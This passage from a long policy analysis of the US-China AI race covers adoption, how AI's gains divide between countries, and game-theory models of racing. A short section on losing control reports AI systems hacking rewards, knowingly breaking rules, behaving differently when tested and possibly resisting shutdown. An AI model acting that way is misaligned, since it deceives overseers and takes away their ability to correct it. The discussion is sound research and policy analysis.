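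But a lack of engineers is only one reason for delay. A hospital might need ten years to reorganise around a new technology, six to retrain staff and redesign the work and four to get approval from regulators, rebuild wards and persuade doctors and patients. If AGI cut the six years to six months, the process would still take four and a half years. Even a far more capable AI could not bring it below four years unless it also shortened the other steps. Narayanan and Kapoor are referring to such limits when they say that a technology spreads at the speed of people and societies. Their argument is much stronger for hospitals than for bookkeeping, where a new firm can run on AI from its first day and take customers from older firms that are still reorganising.

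In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens objects to a different step in Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning. She accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. She's right that one doesn't follow from the other, because we would also expect a slow start from a technology that later speeds up its own adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right about the speed of adoption, because their case rests on the time that people and institutions take to change and does not require AI to resemble electricity in every respect.

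Even enthusiasts may be describing a change that takes years. Patrick McGee, in *China's Robots vs. America's Chatbots*, quotes Demis Hassabis as expecting AGI to be ten times bigger than the industrial revolution and "maybe 10 times faster". Historians often date Britain's industrial revolution from about 1760 to 1840, so a change ten times faster would take about eight years, 16 times as long as a six-month lead.

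The ratio of the lead to the adoption delay matters more than either alone. If adoption takes 30 years, a six-month head start is a sixtieth of that time, and a rival can easily make it up by adopting a little faster. If the delay shrinks to four and a half years, as in the hospital, the same head start is a ninth. The more AGI speeds up its own adoption, the stronger the case that the country that builds it first takes most of the gains.

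Automated engineers would also need computers to run on, so a shortage of chips could hold a country back as a shortage of engineers once did. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian says that China remains far behind in advanced chips and memory and that its abundant electricity cannot make up for this. Qian is writing about progress at the frontier, but an economy that relied on millions of AI workers would need those chips too. The countries Ding describes could train their own engineers, whereas China cannot yet make enough of the best chips and the United States restricts their sale.

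### Renting models from a rival

A country that adopts a rival's technology can be cut off from it, as the German car-parts factory in the earlier example could be if it rented an American model. The United States relied on German chemistry, and the First World War interrupted its supply of German dyes. The American government then seized German chemical patents and licensed them to American firms, which it could do because patents are public documents. A government could not do the same with a model that runs on another country's servers.

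Wei and Solingen think Ding pays too little attention to adopters' dependence on foreign technology. They ask whether reliance on foreign platforms and standards could create bottlenecks for an adopter, and when a dominant country would willingly let its technology spread. Ding does not address these questions in his reply. The adopters in his historical cases mostly bought machines or learned methods, which they kept. The supplier of a rented AI service, however, can raise the price or end the contract after the customer has reorganised around it, when switching is most expensive.

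An adopter has little to fear from depending on one AI supplier if it can easily switch to another. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* describes models as quickly becoming interchangeable. It cites usage data from Cursor, a tool for programmers, where the most popular model changed nearly every month during 2025. This may change if one company builds an AGI that others can't match for a year or more, because adopters would have no equivalent to switch to.

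The United States and China depend less on foreign models than most countries do. American firms can use the best American models, and Chinese firms have domestic ones that are good enough for much of what they do. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China. China depends on foreign technology mainly for chips. The risk of depending on a rival's models therefore falls mostly on third countries, and it is a stronger objection to the claim that any country can win by adopting quickly than to the claim that China can.

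### How much the historical cases prove

Three cases are a small sample, and only the case of the United States and Germany clearly separates invention from adoption. Britain invented much of what it adopted. American companies invented the microprocessor and much of the personal computer, so the United States of the 1990s was not simply good at adopting other people's ideas. Even in the case of the United States and Germany, the New Yorker's figure weakens the leading-sector theory less than it seems to. If American firms pioneered just under a third of the key innovations and three or four other countries shared the rest, the United States could still have been the largest single inventor.

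David Kang argues instead that Japan failed to overtake the United States because it had too few people. He puts its population in the 1990s at about a third of the American figure. Ding corrects this to about half, so Japan would have needed twice the American income per person to match American output, which was unlikely however well it used computers. Ding answers that Japan was a serious challenger, because in the early 1990s its income per person peaked at around 85% of the American level and its total output reached 71%. These figures can't come from the same method, since a country with half the people and 85% of the income per person has about 43% of the output. The 71% probably reflects a very strong yen, which made Japanese output look large in dollars. Kang therefore has the stronger argument about total size. But Ding says he is interested in productivity, and population doesn't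 explain why Japanese workers stopped catching up with American ones.

Kang's point about size, however, favors China, which he estimates could match American output with a quarter of American income per person. Ding disagrees that this would make China an equal, because a large population also needs large spending on welfare and domestic security. He puts China's output at around 65% of America's and says the gap in efficiency is wider.

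Drezner objects that the theory explains the past much better than it guides the present. He says that nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will turn out to be general-purpose, and that the benefits take so long to arrive that no politician would plan for them. Ding replies that researchers have begun to identify such technologies early. One method counts how many classes of patent use a technology's vocabulary. The difficulty of identifying them matters less for AI than for most candidate technologies, because people already use AI for so many kinds of work.

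Ding's account of institutions is a bigger weakness. Wei and Solingen note that he infers which kinds of training work from the fact that diffusion happened, and Ding agrees that he does not specify what distinguishes an effective system from an ineffective one. He points to night lectures in Britain and computer science degrees in the United States, and says both served to widen the base of engineering skill. But almost any successful country will have had something that did this, so the three cases don't show how to tell whether China or the United States has the right institutions for AI today. Ding also makes a statistical comparison of many countries' software engineering skills and their use of computers, and Wei and Solingen think this helps to show that the theory applies outside the great powers.

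Ding also limits his claim about adoption. In Ding (2023), his testimony to a commission set up by the US Congress, he said that it may be right to put innovation first when assessing military power, prestige or control over supply chains. His theory is about which economy becomes the most productive over decades, so Aschenbrenner's claim that a short lead could decide a war has to be judged on other evidence.

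### Ding's assessment of China

People who want Washington to pay more attention to adoption often say that China is winning on that front. Ding agrees that adoption matters but disagrees that China is ahead. In *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (2024), he argues that assessments of China's rise put too much weight on its ability to produce new technology. He thinks China has a "diffusion deficit", meaning that it innovates well but spreads technology poorly, and he expects this to make its rise harder to sustain than its inventions suggest. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, he bases this view on China's slow adoption of other information and communication technologies, regulatory obstacles and a shortage of skilled people. His book concludes that the United States is better placed to train the people AI needs.

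The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view, that China may already be years ahead in deployment. The disagreement arises partly because the sources measure different things. Ding looks at software engineers and firms' use of software, the Stimson Center looks at factories, ports, power grids and hospitals, and Froman stresses industrial robots. China could be ahead in machines and behind in office work. Most definitions of AGI concern cognitive work, so a lead in software would probably matter first, and China's strength in robots would matter more once AI could run them well.

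Some of the evidence for China's success also consists of plans. Froman cites a goal of building AI into 70% of key sectors by 2027 and an official estimate that more than 60% of large manufacturers would use it in some form by the end of 2025. Qian warns that claims about China's AI advantages often mistake ambitions for achievements. Victor Seow, a historian who reviewed Ding's book, argues that someone has to decide what counts as successful uptake and that governments tend to overstate it, which applies to both countries.

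Ding is confident in the United States largely because of its workers' skills, but AGI would be best at supplying skills. If Chinese firms could run capable AI engineers on chips they already had, the American advantage in human engineers would shrink. For now, Ding sees more danger in Washington's choices. In his 2025 reply, he wrote that the United States is well positioned to win the race to spread AI, but that its policymakers are fixated on keeping advanced technology from leaking to China. He urged them at least not to shut out Chinese students, who add to the number of AI engineers in the United States.

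## The view that most gains go to users in every country

A country can gain from AI without adopting it faster than anyone else. A clinic in Ghana that saves money by using an American or Chinese model is better off wherever Ghana stands in the race. Economists have reason to expect users' gains to exceed AI developers' profits, because the inventors of earlier technologies kept very little of the value they created.

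The best-known estimate, from the Yale economist William Nordhaus's *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), is that American innovators kept about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations. Schumpeterian profits, named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, are the extra profits a firm earns from having something new that its rivals can't yet match.

Suppose a firm finds a way to make a $100 product for $10 less. It keeps the whole saving if it leaves the price at $100, but customers get all of it if rivals copy the method and the price falls to $90. Nordhaus estimated how such gains were divided in the American nonfarm business economy from 1948 to 2001 by comparing productivity growth with profits. If firms had kept most of their savings, rising productivity would have increased profits far more than it did. He estimated that innovators kept about 7% of the gain at first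 and judged that these profits then shrank by about 20% a year.

If an innovation saves the economy $100 every year, the innovator gets $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and less than $1 in the tenth. If we discount future money at 9% a year, the innovator's share of the total saving is about 2.2%. The 20% annual fall in profits is a judgement rather than a measurement, but the result doesn't depend much on it. If profits fell by only 10% a year, the share would be about 3.3%, and if they never fell, it would still be only 7%.

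The estimate is an average over thousands of firms, and a few surely kept far more than the average. It also covers one country in a period when most innovations were physical products or processes that competitors could study. It is a good starting guess for AI, but AI companies could keep more if copying them proved unusually hard.

### The falling price of AI

The price of AI has fallen fast. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* tracked the price of the cheapest model that could match GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, on a test of general knowledge. That price fell from $20 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024, a drop of more than 99%. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026), a note from the International Monetary Fund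 (IMF), also reports a drop of over 99% in the price of running certain frontier models.

However, few buyers stay with models of 2022-level ability. They move to newer models, which cost more per token and often use many more tokens, so a company's bill can rise even as the price of any given ability falls sharply. The company is presumably getting more for its money, but how much more is hard to measure.

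A falling price does not prove that users are keeping most of the gain. Some of the fall comes from better chips and more efficient models, and even a monopolist would cut its price somewhat when its costs fell. How the gain is divided depends on the gap between price and cost, which in turn depends on competition.

### How competition divides the gain

Suppose a model does work worth $100 to a foreign firm, such as translating a set of contracts, and costs the supplier $8 to run. If several suppliers can do the job, they will undercut one another until the price is close to the cost, say $10. The firm keeps $90 and the supplier makes $2. If only one supplier can do the job, it might charge $80, since the firm would still rather pay that than go without. The firm keeps $20 and the supplier makes $72. The model creates $92 of value in both cases.

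Now suppose a rival sells a slightly worse model that charges $10 for a rougher translation, worth $85 to the firm. The firm would keep $75 by choosing it, so the leader can't charge more than $25. The leader can charge high prices only if its model is worth much more to customers than the next best one, and a lead of several months on a benchmark may be worth almost nothing to a firm that translates contracts.

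How much users gain also depends on the length of the lead. Suppose a supplier charges $80 for a service that a firm values at $100, until competition cuts the price to $10. If rivals arrive after six months, the firm pays an average of $17 over five years and keeps $83. If they arrive after three years, it keeps $48. Users gain most when leads are short and rivals are numerous, so the length of the American lead matters to people in countries that have no AI companies of their own.

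What matters to users is how far the leading company is ahead of its closest competitor, whichever country that competitor is in. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete with one another, so foreign buyers could still pay low prices even if the United States were years ahead of China. Open-weight models from China push prices down further. The case that most gains go to users would be much weaker if the American companies merged, or if the US government decided who could buy from them and on what terms.

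### Reasons to expect fewer suppliers

Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, another Nobel laureate, doubt that AI will stay competitive. In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021), they argue that one firm can serve a huge market because an extra copy of a program costs almost nothing, while the cost of creating the program keeps others out. A firm with many customers also collects data that improves its product. They expect a few "superstar firms" to result, and a few "superstar countries" to collect the profits while most developing countries are left behind. Digital firms can also charge each customer according to what that customer will pay, which would take away much of the gain that users would otherwise keep.

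Korinek and Stiglitz made this argument in early 2021, and it fits today's AI imperfectly. Large language models turned out to be expensive to run as well as to create, so a big company has less of an advantage than it would with ordinary software. The models have also been easier to imitate than the theory suggests. But frontier models have become far more expensive to create since then, and eventually only a few companies might be able to afford to create them.

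In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) describes how concentration could go much further. Because customers can reach AI over the internet from anywhere, distance does not protect local competitors as it protects a local bakery. Governments worried about growth and about each other might exempt AI companies from ordinary rules, which would help them buy up firms in energy, logistics and other industries. A large part of the world economy would then belong to a few firms, mostly in the United States and China, that could punish a country by cutting off its access. Carvalho presents this as an unlikely extreme. He says this part of the scenario depends on how easy and cheap it is to catch up with the best models, which the optimistic case also depends on.

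Gains can also be concentrated further down the supply chain. To run a large open-weight model, a poor country may have to rent chips and data centres from the same American or Chinese companies. In *The Global Impact of AI*, an IMF working paper, Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025) note that many emerging and low-income countries lack advanced processors and large computing clusters. If these countries used a free model, they would avoid the developer's fee but still have to pay a company to host it.

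### Where the profits go

An AI company can have a lot of revenue and still leave little profit for its home country. In the first nine months of 2025, the Chinese developer MiniMax lost about $512 million on revenue of about $53 million, according to the prospectus for its Hong Kong share sale. More than 70% of that revenue came from outside mainland China. Part of the loss came from accounting changes in the value of its shares, but the company also spent far more than it earned. When investors pay for a service that loses money, they are in effect subsidising its users, many of them abroad.

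The larger American companies earn about half of their revenue abroad. Alphabet, which owns Google, reported that 51% of its 2024 revenue came from outside the United States, and Microsoft's share is similar. These figures include advertising, office software and other products, so they don't show how much either company earns abroad from AI. There is less public evidence for the specialised AI companies. Anthropic said in September 2025 that nearly 80% of consumer use of its Claude models was outside the United States, but use is a poor guide to revenue, because many people use the free version and business customers pay much more than individuals.

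Any profits belong to shareholders, some of whom live in other countries. Foreigners own roughly a fifth of American shares. Norway's government fund holds about 1.5% of the shares in the world's listed companies, so Norwegians receive part of the profits of Microsoft and Nvidia without having built a frontier model. OpenAI's investors include the Japanese company SoftBank. Few people in poor countries own such shares, so share ownership spreads the gains mostly among rich countries.

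A large part of what AI companies earn and borrow goes to their suppliers. Nvidia, the American chip designer, made a profit of $72.9 billion on revenue of $130.5 billion in the year to January 2025. TSMC in Taiwan makes Nvidia's chips, and SK Hynix in South Korea makes much of the specialised memory used with them. SK Hynix's operating profit was about 35% of its revenue in 2024. Foreign investors own more than 70% of TSMC, so most of its dividends go abroad, while Taiwan keeps the wages, the taxes and the rest of the dividends.

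This spending has already affected national growth rates. *AI investment cushions global economy against war shocks, says IMF* (Asoodani, 2026) reports that the IMF's July 2026 outlook described AI investment as softening the effects of war in the Middle East on the world economy. The news site Nukta reports from the same outlook that countries deeply involved in the technology supply chain were growing faster, even where they had to import energy, while many low-income importers with little part in the boom faced weaker activity. These gains come from building data centres, and they don't show who will benefit from the AI that runs in them.

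Governments collect their share through tax, and most of the tax on an AI company's profits goes to its home government. The US federal rate is 21%, but since 2026 it has been about 14% on much of the profit American companies make by serving foreign customers from the United States. A company that makes no profit pays little tax at either rate. Foreign governments can tax the customer instead. If the German car-parts factory in the earlier example keeps its savings as profit, Germany taxes that profit at its ordinary rate. Some countries also tax the foreign sales of digital companies directly. Britain takes 2% of what large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users, but the law dates from before ChatGPT, and a subscription to an AI model does not fit neatly into any of those categories. Korinek and Stiglitz want global rules that let countries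 tax digital transactions inside their borders, one of several proposals for sharing AI's gains deliberately.

### How a country could lose

Korinek and Stiglitz's most important claim is that some countries could end up poorer than before AI, even if every user paid a fair price for it.

They consider a poor country that has workers but hardly any capital. It exports goods that take a lot of labour to make, such as textiles, and uses the proceeds to import other things, such as food. Rich countries combine the labour in those goods with their own machines, software and skilled staff. The model uses a standard equation for world output:

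Y = K^α × L^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, and α is the fraction of income that goes to the owners of capital, with the rest going to labour. An innovation that lets machines replace workers raises α. Output rises, which helps workers, but their share of it falls.

In a world with 200 units of capital and 100 of labour, a new technology that raised capital's share of income (α) from 0.4 to 0.5 would increase world output from about 132 to 141, or 7%. But labour's share would fall from 60% to 50%, and its total income from about 79 to 71, or 11%. The owners of capital would gain about 18, almost twice the increase in world output. A country with only labour to sell would lose the full 11%, because the price of its exports would fall while the price of its imports would not.

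Countries that own some capital lose less. In this example a country breaks even if it has about 47% of the world's average capital per worker, and gains if it has more. This may be why Korinek and Stiglitz think China could be among the winners. China was once the obvious example of a country that sold cheap labour, but they think its economy has changed enough that its advantage now lies elsewhere.

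The outcome also depends on how much capital the world has. With ten units of capital per worker instead of two, the same innovation would raise output by 26% and wages by about 5%, because labour would be so scarce that replacing some of it would be very valuable. The model's numbers have no natural units, so nobody can look up whether the real world has enough capital for wages to rise. Korinek and Stiglitz add that higher returns lead people to build more capital, which raises wages again over time. In a version with only capital and labour, and with the long-run interest rate unchanged, workers always end up better off. If production also needs something whose supply can't easily grow, such as land or minerals, its owners may collect the gains instead, and workers may be permanently worse off.

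A government can tax the winners in its own country and compensate the losers. Nothing equivalent exists between countries, so a textile worker in Cambodia has no claim on the profits of a company in California. Countries that export oil could have a similar problem if AI cuts industry's energy use.

How soon this could happen depends on the kind of AI. Today's models mostly do office work, so they threaten a call-centre worker in the Philippines more than a sewing machine operator. Cerutti and colleagues classify 17% of jobs in the ordinary export industries of low-income countries, such as farming and textiles, as highly exposed to AI, compared with 43% in the United States. The countries in Korinek and Stiglitz's example would be in serious danger only once AI could run cheap robots. AGI might bring that closer, and a country that had grown by exporting textiles would then need another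 way to grow.

### What the IMF's model predicts

Cerutti and colleagues expect every region to gain from AI, but rich countries to gain more. They estimated how much AI would raise productivity in each region and fed the results into a model of the world economy. Each estimate depends on three factors multiplied together: exposure (the share of jobs AI could affect), preparedness (a score for digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and law), and access to the technology. A country that does badly on one factor therefore loses much of the benefit of the others. The preparedness scores are 0.77 for the United States, 0.64 for China and 0.35 for low-income countries.

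They ran the model assuming that AI would raise American productivity over ten years by either 1.5% or 4.3%. Other economists' estimates range from Daron Acemoglu's 0.7% to a median of 6.8% from Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, so even the higher assumption is not extreme. The table gives the resulting gains in output after ten years. The last column multiplies each region's gain in the 4.3% case by the region's size to show how the world's total gain would be divided.

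| Region | Share of world output | Gain, high case | Gain, low case | Share of the world's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 25.1% | 5.4% | 1.8% | 32% |
| Other advanced economies | 17.4% | 4.7% | 1.6% | 19% |
| EU and Switzerland | 18.2% | 4.4% | 1.5% | 19% |
| China | 16.8% | 3.5% | 1.2% | 14% |
| Emerging Latin America, Middle East and Africa | 7.1% | 3.2% | 1.1% | 5% |
| Emerging Asia, Central Asia and Russia | 8.5% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 6% |
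| Low-income countries | 1.5% | 2.7% | 0.9% | 1% |
| Rest of the world | 5.5% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 3% |

World output rises by nearly 4% in the high case and 1.3% in the low one. The paper's introduction puts American gains at 5.6% and 1.9%. More than half of the total gain goes to countries other than the United States and China, which supports the view that users everywhere benefit. But most of that share goes to Europe, Japan and other rich places. The low-income group, which includes two of the world's most populous countries, Nigeria and Bangladesh, gets about 1%.

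In the model, China gains less than the rich countries because more of its people work in factories, where Cerutti and colleagues assume AI is less useful. They acknowledge that they may be underestimating China's gains, since AI could improve robots and machines more than its usefulness in factory jobs implies.

Some of the gain seems to reach poor countries from abroad. The paper's formula, applied to its exposure and preparedness scores, gives low-income countries less than a third of the American productivity boost, yet their output rises half as much as America's. Trade probably explains part of the difference. In the model, AI makes services such as health care and education cheaper in rich countries. The dollar then loses value against poorer countries' currencies, which makes American goods cheaper for them.

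The model's assumptions limit what it can show about profits. AI arrives as a rise in productivity, and no country has to buy it from a foreign supplier who might raise the price. Nobody can own a company in another country, so the model leaves out dividends like those that flow from Taiwan to foreign shareholders. It therefore can't be used to test the supplier example above. It also has no unemployment, and it assumes that having many jobs exposed to AI is purely an advantage. In Korinek and Stiglitz's analysis, poor countries lose because machines replace their workers, while in the IMF's they gain little because machines mostly don't affect their workers. Both could be right at different times, with poor countries gaining a little over the next ten years and losing later if AI learns to do manual work cheaply.

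Cerutti and colleagues also modeled export restrictions and chip shortages by halving the productivity gains of every emerging and low-income country except China. The gain in output in those countries fell by about one percentage point on average, and the American gain became more than three times that of low-income countries. Output in China and the rich countries hardly changed. In this model, restricting access would hurt poor countries without making the United States noticeably richer, though the model leaves out military power and monopoly profits.

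Another experiment raised each emerging or low-income country's preparedness to that of the best-prepared country in its group. This narrowed the gap but did not close it.

### More recent estimates

Later work agrees on the direction. *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies* (Bank for International Settlements, December 2025) covers 56 economies and 16 industries. It finds that industries relying on knowledge and skilled labour gain most from generative AI, and that advanced economies are likely to benefit more in the short term. The World Bank (2026) warns that countries without the physical, digital and institutional foundations for AI risk being left behind.

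The IMF note by Barhoumi and colleagues goes beyond productivity estimates, drawing on a December 2025 workshop where participants worked through two five-year scenarios of rapid AI progress. In one, regulation, infrastructure and slow-moving organisations hold back adoption. In the other, AI spreads quickly through services and industry, and people lose jobs sooner. Rich countries were better placed in both. The participants also expected governments to lose revenue from wage taxes just as they needed to spend more on welfare, which would be hardest on countries that already struggle to collect tax.

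Poor countries sometimes benefit from a new technology because they lack the old one. Cerutti and colleagues give the example of M-Pesa, a service that lets Kenyans send and save money by mobile phone. It reached Kenyans who had never had a bank account, but was less useful in most rich countries, which already had bank branches and cards. A free or very cheap AI doctor could bring similar benefits to places with few human doctors. But M-Pesa ran on phones that people already owned, while an AI doctor would still need a clinic to send patients to, drugs to prescribe and a government willing to let it practise.

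## The view that racing leaves both countries worse off

Critics of racing argue that it could start a war or produce a system that nobody could control, and that either could harm the winner more than winning had helped it. They also doubt that China is pursuing the same goal as the United States, and they accuse both governments of dropping safeguards out of fear of each other.

### What China is racing for

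If China isn't trying to reach AGI first, the United States could slow down without losing much. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the idea of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote him with approval in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They don't see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they think China is not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it wants to reach superintelligence first. They add that much of the lobbying for a race comes from technology companies, which know more about AI than the officials they lobby and have an interest in light regulation. They also doubt that Washington is racing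 consistently, since it has let Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

There is evidence on the other side, beyond CNAS's view that AGI is rising among Beijing's priorities and DeepSeek's open interest in it. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, used Wu's plan to argue that the United States should not stop alone, as Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) recount in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*

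Wu's plan contradicts Ó hÉigeartaigh less directly than it seems to. Ó hÉigeartaigh denies that China is seeking superintelligence to dominate the world, whereas Wu was announcing one company's spending plans. But American companies were pursuing AGI long before the White House published its AI Action Plan. A Chinese company could also build AGI without an order from Beijing, and Beijing might then quickly become interested. The evidence suggests that AGI is the goal of some Chinese companies but not yet the organising goal of Chinese policy.

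*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example that shows how much the case for racing depends on China's intentions. In it, American officials believe that if they build superintelligence, there is a 10% chance they will lose control of it. They also believe that if they don't build it, there is a 20% chance that China will, and they regard that as equally bad whether or not China keeps control. Racing is then less dangerous than holding back. If the officials thought there was only a 5% chance that China would build it, holding back would be less dangerous, even though the technology was the same. Rendall and colleagues worry that American talk of a race could make China more likely to build superintelligence, because China may feel compelled to race once it hears that one is under way.

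### War and sabotage

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Katzke and Futerman accept two assumptions behind such a project: that the first country with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. They then ask what China would do as the project neared success.

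On those assumptions, China would expect to lose its nuclear deterrent, because it could no longer count on retaliating. It might think waiting more dangerous than a limited cyber or conventional attack on American data centres or chip factories. In one war game that Katzke and Futerman cite, countries that were falling behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

On this view, the United States could avoid a Chinese attack in only three ways, and each weakens the case for racing. China might not realise what superintelligence would mean, but then it wouldn't be racing. The United States might keep the project secret, but the project's electricity use, supply chains and staff would probably give it away. Or China might believe it could still win, but only if the race were so close that neither side had time for safety. Spying makes the problem worse, because if China can steal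 the work, the American lead disappears, and if it can't, an attack becomes more tempting.

This argument is strong against Aschenbrenner, who expects a decisive advantage, but weak against people who just want the United States to stay ahead in AI. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that if AI improves gradually, other countries can keep up and nobody gains such an advantage. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even AGI would make a disarming nuclear strike safe to attempt. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that the attacker could never test the plan in real conditions, while the defender could use decoys and keep critical systems off networks. If he is right, countries would lose both their strongest reason to race and their strongest reason to attack.

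Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in the same collection, points out that a state might still attack because it feared a disarming strike that was technically impossible. Rendall and colleagues are less sure that anyone would attack deliberately. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they seem unlikely to start a war with a nuclear power over what looks like harmless computer research. They might change their minds if they saw the other side's AI improving very quickly, and the United States did risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

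An accidental war may be the greater danger. Nobody can count AI systems the way they count missiles, so each side could enter a crisis believing it would win. Racing would also encourage armed forces to automate more decisions, which leaves people less time to correct a mistake. Rendall and colleagues think automation could extend to nuclear launches, citing the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent.

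*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. Countries would not try to dominate AI because they would expect rivals to corrupt their training runs or damage their data centres. A RAND author objects in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat isn't credible, because neither country could do enough damage without nuclear weapons. Governments would also have to tell secret weapons projects from ordinary data centres, and a wrong guess could start the conflict that the proposal is meant to prevent.

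### Losing control

Companies train AI systems partly by rewarding behaviour that scores well, but the score only approximates what people want, and capable systems often find ways to raise it that their makers didn't intend. Rendall and colleagues cite cases in which AI systems knowingly broke rules to get a reward, and they refer to reports on the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Today's systems can also frequently tell when researchers are testing them and sometimes behave differently, so good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of good behaviour afterwards. The fear is that a much more capable system with the wrong goals would resist correction, because being switched off would make almost any goal harder to reach.

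No one has measured how likely this is. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, 40% thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, according to Rendall and colleagues. Those answers are opinions about a technology that doesn't exist yet, and an AI that seeks power might not get it. Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define something people can't currently conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat isn't improbable just because it is hard to conceive of, and give the example of viruses before modern medicine.

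Katzke and Futerman argue that losing control of superintelligence must be more likely if the technology brings a decisive military advantage, though they don't estimate the probability. They reason that a system strong enough to overwhelm the world's armies would be a mortal danger to its own makers if they lost control of it. One country could get that far ahead only if AI improved extremely fast, which would leave little time to develop methods of control. A race would also move researchers and chips from work on control to making models more capable.

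The wrong people could also gain control of a superintelligence. Those in charge of it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, and Katzke and Futerman think this would make a coup far more likely. Many Americans want to win the race in order to protect democracy, but a hurried, secret project would give voters no say in how it used its power.

### Why each country cuts safety

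In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor in China, describes governments that drop safety rules because they fear the other country will get ahead, and so expose themselves to the same dangers as their rival. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on AI regulation by US states, after the ban's supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China. The ban did not become law. In its submission on the AI Action Plan, OpenAI described a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030".

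Abiri thinks the speed a country gains from deregulation is worth little, since rivals catch up within months. His claim that good regulation often helps innovation is harder to accept for AI, because much of the research he relies on concerns environmental rules. A rule that made a company test a model for six months would probably delay the company by six months, at least the first time.

A simple game shows why two governments might both cut safety when both would prefer not to. Suppose the prize for leading in AI is worth 10. If both countries hold back, they share it. If both race, they waste some of it and get 4 each. If only one races, it gets 9 and the other gets nothing. The table lists the American result first.

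| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 5, 5 | 0, 9 |
| United States races | 9, 0 | 4, 4 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 9 by racing and 5 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 4 by racing and 0 by holding back. The United States therefore does better by racing in either case. China faces the same choice, so both race and get 4, though both could have had 5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best move leaves both worse off than if both had held back.

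Now suppose that a race, by one country or both, has a 50% chance of ending in a disaster that destroys the prize and leaves each country with a payoff of −1. A country that races alone can expect half of 9 minus half of 1, or 4. The same calculation gives 1.5 for each country when both race, and −0.5 for a country that holds back while the other races.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
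| United States holds back | 5, 5 | −0.5, 4 |
| United States races | 4, −0.5 | 1.5, 1.5 |

Katzke and Futerman think a trust dilemma describes superintelligence better than a prisoner's dilemma does. In a trust dilemma, if China holds back, the United States does better by holding back too. If China races, the United States does better by racing, since it would suffer from a disaster caused by Chinese AI anyway and racing at least gives it a chance of winning. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable outcomes.

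The trust needed for restraint depends on the payoffs. In this example, holding back is the better choice only if the United States is more than two-thirds sure that China will hold back. Katzke and Futerman's table gives each country 10 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 2 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone. With those payoffs, the United States would only need to be more than 11% sure. They say their analysis holds even if the two countries only slightly prefer restraint. Mutual restraint would still be stable in that case, but two suspicious governments would be much less likely to reach it.

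A 50% chance of disaster is also very high. Roussel and colleagues use 15% for a race, based on surveys of AI researchers. At 15%, restraint is stable only if each country would lose at least 18 or so in a disaster, nearly twice the value of the prize. At 5%, the loss would have to be about 71. Someone thinking of human extinction will find either loss plausible, but a government thinking of a bad cyberattack or a financial crash will not, so the two could agree about the probabilities and still disagree about whether to race.

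### What the published models find

The published models mostly confirm that the result depends on how governments weigh the prize against the danger. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), assumes that exactly one country develops AGI and that each chooses between a normal pace and a faster, riskier one. Countries are more likely to speed up when the advantage of being first is larger than the perceived risk. When the risk is larger, cooperation becomes more stable, though they may still speed up. The country that comes second also gains something in this model, because it can adopt AGI once the other has built it. If Ding is right that adopters gain most, the second country's reward may be nearly as large as the first's, leaving much less reason to take risks.

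RAND's 2026 models are more pessimistic. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a prisoner's dilemma played once, in which cooperation brings the most economic growth but the two countries end up sabotaging each other. Root then adds new AGI-enabled weapons, repeated rounds and the option of striking first, and each makes the competition worse. The effect of repetition is surprising, since players who will meet again can often keep an agreement by punishing whoever breaks it. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds dangers that accumulate and threaten everyone, such as misuse and loss of control. This agrees with the second table above, in which shared danger makes restraint stable but not certain.

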